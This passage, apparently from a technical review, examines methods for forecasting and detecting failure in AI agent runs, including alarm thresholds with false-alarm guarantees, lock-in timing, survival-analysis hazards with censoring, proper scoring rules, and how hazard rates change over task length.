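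The false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. With the threshold at 0.3, 120 of the 600 alarms are false, or 20%. If nine runs in ten succeeded and the monitor kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, 1,000 runs would produce 96 correct alarms and 216 false ones. About 69% of alarms would then be false, and a supervisor would soon learn to ignore them.

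The last two columns of the table differ only in whether missed failures count as a lead of zero. If missed failures are left out, a monitor that catches only one failure in a hundred can still have a very high average lead, provided it catches that one at the first step. Counting them as zero makes the average depend on both how many failures the monitor catches and how early it catches them, so the average has to be read alongside recall.

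### How early is early enough

The choice of endpoint matters even more. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and marked three moments in each: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; lock-in, after which the agent never made a correct recovery; and the first visible sign that something had gone wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

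Suppose that a failed run follows these medians exactly and a monitor raises an alarm at step 14:

| Endpoint | Step | The alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| End of the run | 27 | 13 steps before |
| First visible sign | 16 | 2 steps before |
| Lock-in | 12 | 2 steps after |
| Decisive error | 7 | 7 steps after |

This alarm comes with nearly half of the run left, so it is a good one for a supervisor who wants to save computing, but it may come too late to save the task.

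In one failed run, the agent tried at step 2 to enter a code repository with a command that failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and started building a website in the wrong directory. By step 6 it was locked in to this mistake, but nothing looked wrong until 17 steps later, at step 23, when another command reported that there was no repository. An alarm at step 10 would have come 4 steps after lock-in and 13 steps before the first symptom.

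The median time between the decisive error and lock-in is one step. This is less than the gap between the two medians because the median of a difference needn't equal the difference of the medians. In 39% of the failed runs there was no time between the two, while in 239 of them, about a fifth, the agent had more than ten steps. A monitor that detects errors perfectly but takes three steps to do it would be in time for fewer than half of the failures.

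These figures depend on judgements made in hindsight. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled them, with high agreement. Lock-in means only that this agent didn't recover on its own. A person who told the agent at step 14 that it was in the wrong directory might well have saved the website. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones studied, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and stronger agents may make their decisive errors later or notice them sooner.

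Detecting errors is not enough either. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every error would interrupt most of the good runs. Successful runs were more likely than failed ones to respond to an error signal before recovery became impossible (92% compared with 37%).

Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the beginning of a run without knowing how it ended. It was right 82% of the time when it flagged a run as locked in, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. Its median lead before lock-in was zero, but even a perfect monitor would have had no lead, because the monitor was asked to judge whether the run had already passed lock-in. The low recall is more informative. The gain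 from adding the requirements suggests one reason for it, which is that a monitor can't detect that an agent has ignored an instruction if the monitor hasn't been given that instruction.

### Treating the early steps of a failed run as sound

If a failed run's decisive error comes at step 7, the first six steps may have been good. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the training labels in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*. In each failed run, a language model marked the key step, the first critical error that the agent never corrected and that was associated with the failure. Prefixes (the run up to a given step) before the key step were labelled "on track", like all prefixes of successful runs, and later ones were labelled "tending toward failure". On 150 runs that people also labelled, the model's key step was within one step of theirs 80% of the time.

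The data were 2,183 runs by five models on two sets of web tasks. The predictor was a logistic regression. Its inputs were visible behaviour, such as repeated actions and error messages, and how much the agent's intended next move varied when the agent was asked for it ten times. With ordinary outcome labels and a threshold of 0.5, the predictor would have stopped 87–93% of the successful runs. With key-step labels, this fell to about 28%.

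Pan and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that outcome labels conflict, because the same opening moves are labeled as failing in one run and succeeding in another. But a model learns probabilities from such conflicts. If an agent solves a task in half of its attempts and always opens the same way, half of the openings are labeled as failing, and a model trained on them learns a failure risk of 0.5, which is correct. Key-step labels give the same opening a risk of zero, because the agent hasn't made its mistake yet.

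The key-step score therefore estimates the probability that the agent has already made an error it won't correct. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the probability of the final outcome. Its true value can't exceed the true risk of failure, since every such error ends in failure, and it can be much lower before the key step. That probably explains much of the fall in false alarms. When the labels mark fewer prefixes as failing, the predicted risks all fall, so fewer of them cross 0.5, even if the predictor is no better at telling good runs from bad.

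A fairer test fixes the false-alarm rate and compares the share of failures each predictor detects. When Pan and colleagues allowed alarms in at most 20% of successful runs, their best predictors detected 44.3% of failures on one benchmark and 44.5% on the other. Predictors using Zhang, Xiong and Wu's token-probability features, adapted to unfinished runs, detected 41.9% and 40.4%. With alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, the best predictors detected about a quarter of failures. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were optimized on the same runs used for the comparison.

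In this test, an alarm before the key step counts as a miss. That makes sense if an alarm means "the agent has just gone wrong", but if it means "this run will probably fail", an earlier alarm is more useful because it leaves the most time to respond. A forecaster that correctly gives a hopeless task a low chance of success at the first step would score badly.

### Why checking at every step causes more false alarms

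Each new forecast is another chance for a successful run to fall below the threshold and raise a false alarm. With the threshold at 0.3 in the example, 20% of successful runs are below it after the first check and 8% after the second, but 24% are below it at least once. The increase is small because there are only two checks. If a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of successful runs at each of thirty steps, independently, 45% of them would have at least one false alarm. Neighbouring forecasts are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the false-alarm rate over a whole run can still be far higher than the rate at one step.

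Calibration doesn't solve this, and it can mislead even when there is only one check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.005 in 99% of runs and 0.5 in the other 1%. A supervisor who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% stops every run whose forecast is below 0.01. But only about 1% of runs succeed, and about half of those have a forecast of 0.005, so the rule stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

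### A threshold with a guarantee

Sadhuka and colleagues start from the false-alarm rate that a supervisor will accept over a whole run, here called the budget b, and work out the threshold from it. Their method treats each run as a test of the hypothesis that it will succeed. The evidence against this hypothesis is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the scores seen so far in a failed run divided by their probability in a successful one. By Bayes' rule, it equals

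M_t = ((1 − F_t) / F_t) × (π / (1 − π)),

where F_t is the probability of success given the scores so far and π is the overall success rate. The first factor is the current odds of failure and the second is the prior odds of success. When the forecast equals the overall success rate, M_t is 1, and it rises as failure becomes more likely. In the example π is 0.5, so the second factor is 1. A forecast of 0.2 gives a ratio of 4, and a forecast of 0.05 gives 19.

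Among runs that will succeed, this ratio is a martingale, meaning its average next value equals its current value. For example, if the forecast after the first check is 0.8, the ratio is 0.25. Of the runs at that point that will succeed, 95% move to a forecast of 0.95, with a ratio of 1/19, and 5% move to a forecast of 0.2, with a ratio of 4. The average next ratio is 0.95 × 1/19 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.25.

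By Ville's inequality (1939), this limits false alarms. In successful runs, the chance that M_t ever reaches 1/b is at most b, however many times the monitor looks. To see why, imagine many gamblers playing a fair game, each starting with one dollar and stopping if they reach 1/b dollars. They have one dollar each on average when the game ends, so at most a fraction b of them can have 1/b dollars.

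With a budget of 0.25, the threshold is 4, and the monitor raises an alarm when the forecast is 0.2 or lower. In the example, this happens in 24% of successful runs, just under the 25% limit. These runs stop with a ratio of 4 and the other 76% end with 1/19, so the average ratio is 0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 1/19 = 1, as a fair bet requires.

The rule raises an alarm when the forecast odds of success have fallen to b times their starting value. The forecast at which this happens depends heavily on how often the agent usually succeeds. With a budget b of 10%, the alarm comes at a forecast of 0.29 for an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs, 0.09 for one that succeeds in half, and 0.024 for one that succeeds in 20%. Stopping every run whose forecast drops below 0.1 would therefore stop the first agent too late and the third too early.

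All this assumes that the probabilities are exact. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them with a separate logistic regression at each step, using all the scores that a verifier (a model that rates the agent's progress) has given so far. Because the estimates contain errors, they don't rely on 1/b but set the threshold from past runs:

1. They take successful runs that weren't used to fit the regressions and record the highest value that M_t reached in each.
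2. They sort these maxima and choose one near the top as the threshold.
3. They choose it high enough that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than the permitted share of future successful runs will exceed it.

Using each run's maximum accounts for the repeated checks. For an overall budget of 10%, their experiments allowed a 9% false-alarm rate and a 1% chance that the threshold is too low. These settings require at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so a new model or a new kind of task requires new calibration runs.

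The tests covered three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The calibrated threshold kept false alarms within every budget tried on all six datasets. A version that used Ville's threshold directly, with a random adjustment at the last step, went over budget on four of the six, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios.

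On HotpotQA, with a very generous budget of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Estimated ratio, Ville's threshold with the random adjustment | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The first and last rows use the same kind of threshold, so Sadhuka and colleagues credit the difference in recall to the likelihood ratio. But the method in the last row also raised far fewer false alarms than it was allowed, probably because the verifier output its scores as text and often repeated the same few numbers, which left few possible thresholds. The difference in recall would likely be smaller if both methods had the same false-alarm rate.

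The ratio also gave earlier alarms in most cases. On one of the mathematics sets, with a budget of 30%, it raised the alarm in failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. These are fairly short tasks, though, so a good result on them doesn't show that the method would give useful warnings in a fifty-step software repair.

### Warning of failure within a fixed number of steps

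In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on longer tasks, using 62,227 recorded runs from four benchmarks that cover web browsing, customer service, command-line work and the use of written skills. Their monitor turns each step into a short record, assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 learned categories and passes the category to a small recurrent network, which updates the estimated risk of failure. The monitor learns only from each run's final outcome.

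The monitor predicts the risk that the run will end in failure within H further steps, where H is the warning horizon. With H = 3, a failed run of 20 steps has a failure label at steps 17 to 20. Step 16 counts as safe, even if the agent ruined the task at step 5. A low risk can therefore mean either that the run will succeed or that it will fail more than H steps later. Hazards handle this timing more directly. If H is infinite, the monitor predicts eventual failure, and the risk is 1 − F_t as usual.

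Huang and colleagues set each threshold with a nominal false-alarm budget of 10%, again using the maxima of successful calibration runs. Averaged over horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% on the four benchmarks. Lead ranged from 0.15 to 0.39, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for four older methods from business-process monitoring and computer-log anomaly detection.

The unit of lead here is the share of the run that remains when the alarm comes, averaged over all failed runs, with zero for those that the monitor missed. A lead of 0.15 is neither a number of steps nor a typical warning in the runs it caught. The averages also hide a large difference between short horizons and the infinite one:

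| Benchmark | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, H infinite | Lead, H infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench (also written Tau2-Bench) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On WebArena, the lead was below 0.10 at all three finite horizons, which is no better than the range of the older methods. At H = 3 it was 0.035. Dividing by the recall of 0.514 gives an average lead of 0.07 for the failures the monitor caught, or about one step in a fifteen-step run. The overall average of 0.15 comes mostly from the infinite horizon.

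These results favor ordinary running forecasts. On these benchmarks, predicting eventual failure gave much earlier alarms than predicting imminent failure and lowered recall by no more than 12 percentage points. On WebArena, it gave both earlier alarms and higher recall. At the opposite extreme, an older method based on principal component analysis caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with a lead of only 0.04 to 0.08.

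The false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded its budget. On τ²-Bench, it was between 10.8% and 13.1% at all six horizons. Huang and colleagues' method limits the rate only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. Sadhuka and colleagues' stricter method makes this less likely, but it sets a higher threshold and so misses some failures.

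A bigger doubt is how much of the long lead comes from watching the agent. Every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs, so the monitor could have learned which tasks were hard. That knowledge can inflate alarm measures just as it inflates AUROC. The two repair tasks from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every attempt at the hard task has a recall of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and almost the longest possible lead.

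Such an alarm can still be useful, since those runs will probably fail, but the monitor could have raised it before the run began. An evaluator can test how much seeing the run improves the monitor's forecasts by comparing it with a monitor that sees only the task, or by measuring recall and false alarms within each task. Huang and colleagues say that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

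### Trading accuracy against delay

A supervisor who waits for more evidence will be right more often but will have less time to act. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, express this trade-off in one objective. A stopping rule should maximise the expected value of

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay),

where α is a preference between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. An alarm counts as a prediction of failure, and a run that ends without one counts as a prediction of success. A high α favours accuracy and should lead to later alarms.

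This is a reasonable summary, but it does not separate false alarms from missed failures, and supervisors care about the difference. Baidya and colleagues note that their objective weights the two errors equally, and no choice of α can change that. In the example with two checks, the alarm below 0.3 is correct for 860 runs in 1,000 (480 failures with an alarm and 380 successes without one). The alarm below 0.1 is also correct for 860 (380 failures and 480 successes). Because the first rule is equally accurate and warns earlier, it scores better on the objective for every α below 1, even though it interrupts six times as many good runs.

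A forecast can warn of failure early only if evidence of the failure appears early. Baidya and colleagues had three language models read complete failed runs from five datasets and rate each turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The datasets covered customer support, appointment booking, persuasion, tool use and household tasks in ALFWorld. Only 4.7–11.3% of the turns averaged 4 or more, and the first of these came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the run. People who rated 50 of the runs found the same pattern, and their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with the models' ratings.

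This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who place the decisive error in the first quarter of a typical failed run, but they studied different tasks and asked a different question. A turn can look highly relevant because it reveals a failure rather than because it causes one, and on Terminal-Bench the median first visible sign of failure also came more than halfway through the median run. If both findings hold more widely, failures often start early but become recognisable late. No honest forecaster could warn of them early without also stopping many good runs, because good and bad runs would still look alike at that point.

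Baidya and colleagues first train a model on complete runs to learn which turns contribute most to the outcome, so that they can make better use of rare evidence. A second model learns to estimate these contributions using only the turns so far, and a third combines the estimates with an ordinary forecast of failure. A rule called α-STOP then decides when to raise the alarm, based on the forecast, the evidence from individual turns, the time and the chosen α. They first train the rule to imitate a simple threshold, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Because α is an input, a user can change it to get earlier or later alarms without retraining the rule.

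The main measure in their tests was hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–earliness plot that a method covers with its different settings. α-STOP beat the best earlier learned stopping rules by 3–42%. The comparison with a plain threshold on the same forecast is more sobering:

| Dataset | α-STOP | Plain threshold | Better of two earlier learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.681 |
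| Appointment booking | 0.584 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Persuasion | 0.757 | 0.675 | 0.609 |
| AppWorld (tool use) | 0.744 | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| ALFWorld | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.869 |

The plain threshold beat both earlier rules on every dataset, and α-STOP improved on it by only 4% and 1% on the two datasets with AI agents. Its gains were larger on conversations. So for agents, most of the result came from the forecast, and a supervisor with a good forecast may lose little by using a simple threshold. The tests measured earliness as the average time of the alarm in runs that had one, so missed failures don't count against a rule. Baidya and colleagues therefore also compared earliness with recall, and found that α-STOP's advantage didn't come from raising fewer alarms.

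### What alarms leave out

The main objection to the early-warning view is that it considers only which side of the threshold a probability falls on. A forecaster that gives 0 whenever the true probability in the example is below 0.3, and 1 otherwise, has the same recall, false-alarm rate and lead as the truthful forecaster at that threshold. But it forecasts certain success at the start of every run, when the true probability is 0.5. Its average Brier loss is 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the truthful forecaster and 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

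This matters when a supervisor wants a different threshold, such as 0.1, because the runs originally forecast at 0.2 and those at 0.05 now all have a forecast of 0. Reporting results at many thresholds would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't test whether the probabilities are right.

Defenders of alarms can reply that a good average score doesn't help a supervisor if the forecaster fails at the threshold that matters. The forecaster that ignores the second check has a Brier loss of 0.19, but its forecasts never fall below 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.1 it never raises an alarm. A cruder forecaster that outputs 0 below 0.1 and 1 otherwise has twice the loss, 0.38, but catches 76% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4%. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the first forecaster can't catch any failures without a false-alarm rate of at least 20%.

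The reply is convincing when the threshold is fixed and there are enough past runs to calibrate it. Even a score that isn't a probability then works, as long as it ranks bad runs below good ones. The reply is weaker when interruptions do more harm in some tasks than in others, because the supervisor then has to work out a new threshold from the amount of harm, which requires accurate probabilities.

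## Forecasting when a run will succeed or fail

Suppose two agents each have a 62.5% chance of eventually completing a task. One takes 12.5 steps on average to succeed or fail, and the other takes 125. If both forecast 0.625 after every step, both are right, and a proper score for eventual success doesn't distinguish between them. But a supervisor with enough compute for 20 steps would much rather run the faster agent.

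The strongest case for forecasting timing is that someone deciding what to do with the next ten steps needs to know whether the run will fail soon, not just whether it will ever fail. The finite-horizon warnings that Huang and colleagues tested meet this need only in part, because a low risk of failure can mean either that the run will soon succeed or that it will fail later. Some runs also hit a limit before they succeed or fail, which leaves an ordinary score with no outcome to use. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for events to happen, has tools for these problems.

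### Two hazards and a step limit

The hazard of an event at step t is the chance that it happens at that step, given that it hasn't happened before. The survival curve S(t) gives the chance that it still hasn't happened after step t. If the hazards are λ_1, λ_2 and so on, then

S(t) = (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t).

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must get every step right and has a 99% chance of doing so at each one. Such an agent is more likely than not to have failed by step 69.

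A run can end in success or failure but not both, so these are competing events, each with its own hazard. If the success hazard is s_t and the failure hazard is f_t, a run that is still going continues past step t with probability 1 − s_t − f_t. The chance that a run succeeds exactly at step t is S(t − 1) × s_t, where S(t − 1) is now the chance that neither event has happened by step t − 1.

For the fast agent above, let the success hazard be 0.05 and the failure hazard 0.03 at every step, with a limit of 20 steps:

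| After step | Succeeded | Failed | Still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.128 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.212 | 0.434 |
| 15 | 0.446 | 0.268 | 0.286 |
| 20 | 0.507 | 0.304 | 0.189 |

50.7% of runs succeed, 30.4% fail and 18.9% are unfinished. The slow agent has hazards of 0.005 for success and 0.003 for failure. After 20 steps, it has succeeded in 9% of runs and failed in 6%, and the other 85% are unfinished.

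An easy mistake is to analyse only the failures and treat each success as a run we stopped observing. This gives a 45.6% chance of failure within 20 steps (1 − 0.97^20) instead of 30.4%. The higher figure is the share of runs that would fail in that time if success never ended a run, which a supervisor can't observe and doesn't need to know.

The limit also changes what the forecast should be. With no limit, the chance of eventual success is 0.05/0.08 = 0.625 for as long as the run continues. If an unfinished run counts as a failure, the chance is 0.507 at the start, 0.354 for a run still going at step 10, and 0.213 at step 15. The chance falls even though nothing has gone wrong, because the agent has fewer steps left in which to succeed. A supervisor who stops runs when their chance of success drops below 0.3 would stop this one after step 13.

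Each small fall in the forecast exactly balances the chance that the run succeeds at the next step and the forecast jumps to 1. An evaluator who saw only the falling forecasts might wrongly conclude that the agent was losing confidence without reason.

### Learning from runs that stopped early

A censored run is one that stopped before anyone knew its outcome. Discarding such runs wastes information and biases the results, because long runs are the most likely to hit a limit.

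Of 1,000 runs of the fast agent, about 811 would succeed or fail within the limit, and all 1,000 together would take about 10,141 steps. Dividing 811 by 10,141 gives the correct combined hazard of 0.08. If the evaluator discards the 189 unfinished runs, the remaining 811 account for only 6,368 steps, so the estimated hazard rises to 0.127 and the average run appears to last 7.8 steps instead of 12.5.

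The correct calculation counts each censored run only for the steps in which it was observed. If observation stopped after step 20, the calculation includes the fact that the run had not ended by then and assumes nothing about step 21.

### Scoring a forecast of when

A timing forecast gives a probability to each possible ending: success at step 1, failure at step 1, success at step 2, and so on. The censored log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what the evaluator saw. For the fast agent, a truthful forecaster scores log(0.92^9 × 0.05) = −3.75 if the run succeeds at step 10. If the run is still unfinished after step 20, the score is log(0.92^20) = −1.67.

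This score can distinguish between the two agents described at the start of the section. A forecaster that used the slow agent's hazards for the fast agent would still put eventual success at 0.625, but its expected log score would be −4.53, compared with −3.36 for the truthful forecaster.

Honest forecasts do best because the score is a sum of ordinary log scores, one for each step. At every step the forecaster gives probabilities for succeeding, failing and continuing, and the next step shows which happened. The argument requires that the decision to stop a run reveals nothing, beyond what the forecaster already knew, about how the run would have continued. Raghu and colleagues credit Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022) with proving the general result for censored event times in *Survival regression with proper scoring rules and monotonic neural networks*.

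Brier loss needs a yes-or-no event, such as "succeeds within 20 steps", and it needs a correction for runs whose answer is missing. Suppose an evaluator randomly gives half of 1,000 runs a limit of 10 steps and the other half a limit of 20:

| Runs | Number | Successes within 20 steps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by step 10, under either limit | 565.6 | 353.5 | 1 |
| Still going at step 10, limit 20 | 217.2 | 76.8 | 2 |
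| Cut off at step 10 | 217.2 | unknown | 0 |

Using only the known answers, without weights, gives a success rate of 430.3/782.8 = 0.550, so a forecaster would score best by saying 0.55. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting corrects this. The evaluator had a one-in-two chance of learning the answer for a run that lasted beyond step 10, so each such run with a known answer counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar run that the limit cut off. The weighted success rate is (353.5 + 2 × 76.8)/1,000 = 0.507, and the honest forecast scores best again.

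Weighting can't help if every run has the same 10-step limit, because the evaluator then never sees what happens after step 10 and has no later observations to weight.

### Why some survival scores reward the wrong forecast

The concordance index, a popular measure in survival analysis, measures how often, in a pair of runs, the run that failed first also had the higher predicted risk. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. More seriously, it can score a false ranking higher than the true one.

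Suppose 30% of runs of task A fail, all at step 1, and 40% of runs of task B fail, all at step 9. A run of B is then more likely to fail within ten steps. If we compare one run of each, the run of A fails first with probability 0.30, and the run of B fails first with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A forecaster that wrongly ranks A as riskier therefore wins more of these comparisons than one that ranks them correctly. This happens because the c-index scores forecasts on which run fails first, rather than on which is more likely to fail by step 10. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) reach this conclusion in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*.

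Raghu and colleagues also list integrated Brier-style scores, which average the Brier loss over many cutoff times, among the measures that can fail to be proper. Wrong censoring weights can cause this. In the example above, suppose that a quarter of runs on hard-looking tasks and three-quarters of runs on easy-looking tasks get the 20-step limit. The overall share is still one half, so an evaluator who ignores the difference gives every late run a weight of 2. If both kinds of task have the fast agent's hazards, the honest forecast is 0.507 for each, but the best-scoring forecasts are 0.55 for the hard-looking tasks and 0.48 for the easy-looking ones. As with length-dependent weights in the trajectory score, the weight is correlated with the outcome given what the forecaster knows.

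*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extends several proper scores to censored data. According to Raghu and colleagues, it also works out when such weights are valid. For an agent benchmark with a fixed limit, the log score is simpler because it needs no weights.

### Forecasting again among the runs still going

A hazard model fitted at the start of a run soon becomes out of date, since the agent has meanwhile read files, run tests and made mistakes. Landmarking deals with this by starting afresh at chosen steps. At step 10, for instance, the evaluator

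1. keeps only the runs still going,
2. describes each one using only what has happened by then,
3. asks for the chances of success, failure and neither over a fixed window, such as the next five steps, and
4. scores these forecasts separately from those made at other landmarks.

When the limit is at least five steps away, the right forecast for the fast agent at every landmark is 0.213 for success within five steps, 0.128 for failure and 0.659 for neither. A better-informed forecaster has to score better than this forecast.

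Landmarking prevents an easy mistake in analyzing agent logs, which is to compare runs in which the agent ever ran the tests with runs in which it never did. The first group will last longer even if testing has no effect, because a longer run offers more chances to test. Landmarking removes this bias by taking only the runs still going at a fixed step, such as step 10, and comparing those in which the agent had tested by then with those in which it had not.

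### Hazards in studies of agents

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a discrete-time hazard model to 84,540 runs by eight language models. In each run, a version of the marshmallow test, the agent had 20 steps at which it could claim a reward of 1 and end the run or keep waiting for a reward of 2. They used logistic regression to model the log-odds of claiming at each step as a baseline for that step plus effects for the language model and the experimental condition, such as whether agents could see what others were doing.

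The event is therefore a choice to claim the smaller reward rather than a failure to do a task, and about one run in six ended with it. Runs that reached step 20 count as censored, although their outcome was known and was the best one available. This treatment is correct for studying when agents claim the smaller reward, but a forecast of success would count these runs as successes.

The overall claim rate was 17.6% and the "initial" rate 6.2%. If "initial" refers to the first step, as seems likely, the hazard at that step was about nine times its average over the later steps. Agents gave impulse as their reason for 42.6% of claims in the first six steps but only 16.0% in the last six, when weighing costs and benefits was the most common reason. A single average hazard would hide both patterns. However, the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and choosing to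 wait is very different from repairing software.

Wang and colleagues use a simple Markov chain to show how errors could affect the hazard of real task failure. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimated from data. With no recovery, about 11% of runs get through 100 steps without failing, and with r = 0.25, about 64% do.

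The chain also shows why a hazard averaged over runs is a poor guide to a single run. With no recovery, the average failure hazard rises from zero at step 1 to about 0.011 at step 11 and eventually to nearly 0.03, because a growing share of the surviving runs contain an error. But each run's own hazard is zero until it contains an error and 0.05 after that.

How far a forecast should fall after an error depends on the agent's recovery rate, r. The chance of avoiding failure over the next 20 steps drops from 0.82 to 0.36 if the agent never recovers, but only from 0.92 to 0.78 if r is 0.25. A forecaster that detects every error can still be badly wrong without a good estimate of r.

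Evidence on recovery is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite one result in which a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. This fits a hazard that rises after errors, though harder tasks may cause both the first failure and the later ones. For their own study, they had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but the response never fully removed it. A sample of failed runs leaves out the recoveries that led to success, however, and these were common on Terminal-Bench.

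The annotated runs also pose a problem for the timing view. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output, so the "time of failure" was when the system submitted its answer. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. A failure hazard fitted to such endings would mostly describe when agents submit wrong answers, but a supervisor would rather know when the fault occurred.

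### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In the best-known hazard argument about agents, time is measured by task length. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had agents attempt 170 tasks and timed people on the same tasks. For each agent, it estimated the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant chance of failure per minute of the time a human would take explains the results. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to succeed on both days. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents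 recover poorly from their mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a factor of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports a factor of four to six across models. That is harder to explain as noise, since the factor is larger than predicted for all the models, although they were tested on the same tasks.

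Human performance fitted the pattern even less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord gave 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The gap is therefore much larger than he stated.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves,

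S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

in which the hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and every model's was significantly below 1. METR's factor of four to six points the same way, since it corresponds to a k between about 0.82 and 0.63.

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the hazard falls within any task, however. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each:

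| Task length | Success, easy | Success, hard | Average | Constant hazard fitted at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 4 hours | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.229 |
| 8 hours | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.127 | 0.052 |

The average falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If tasks may differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with any within-task k of 0.6 or more, so more data of the same kind can't show whether the hazard within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

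Under some assumptions, repeated runs can show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a two-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a four-hour task. In the table, two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed with probability (0.707² + 0.25²)/2 = 0.281, which equals the average for four hours. Two short runs are easier than one long run if the hazard rises during the task, and harder if it falls. Under the Weibull model, two runs of length t are as likely to both succeed as one run of length 2^(1/k) × t is to succeed.

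Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five frontier models indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times to avoid shared glitches. In the newer release, three of the five frontier models that allowed this comparison also had intervals indicating a rising hazard, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. According to a related figure Zhao cites, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

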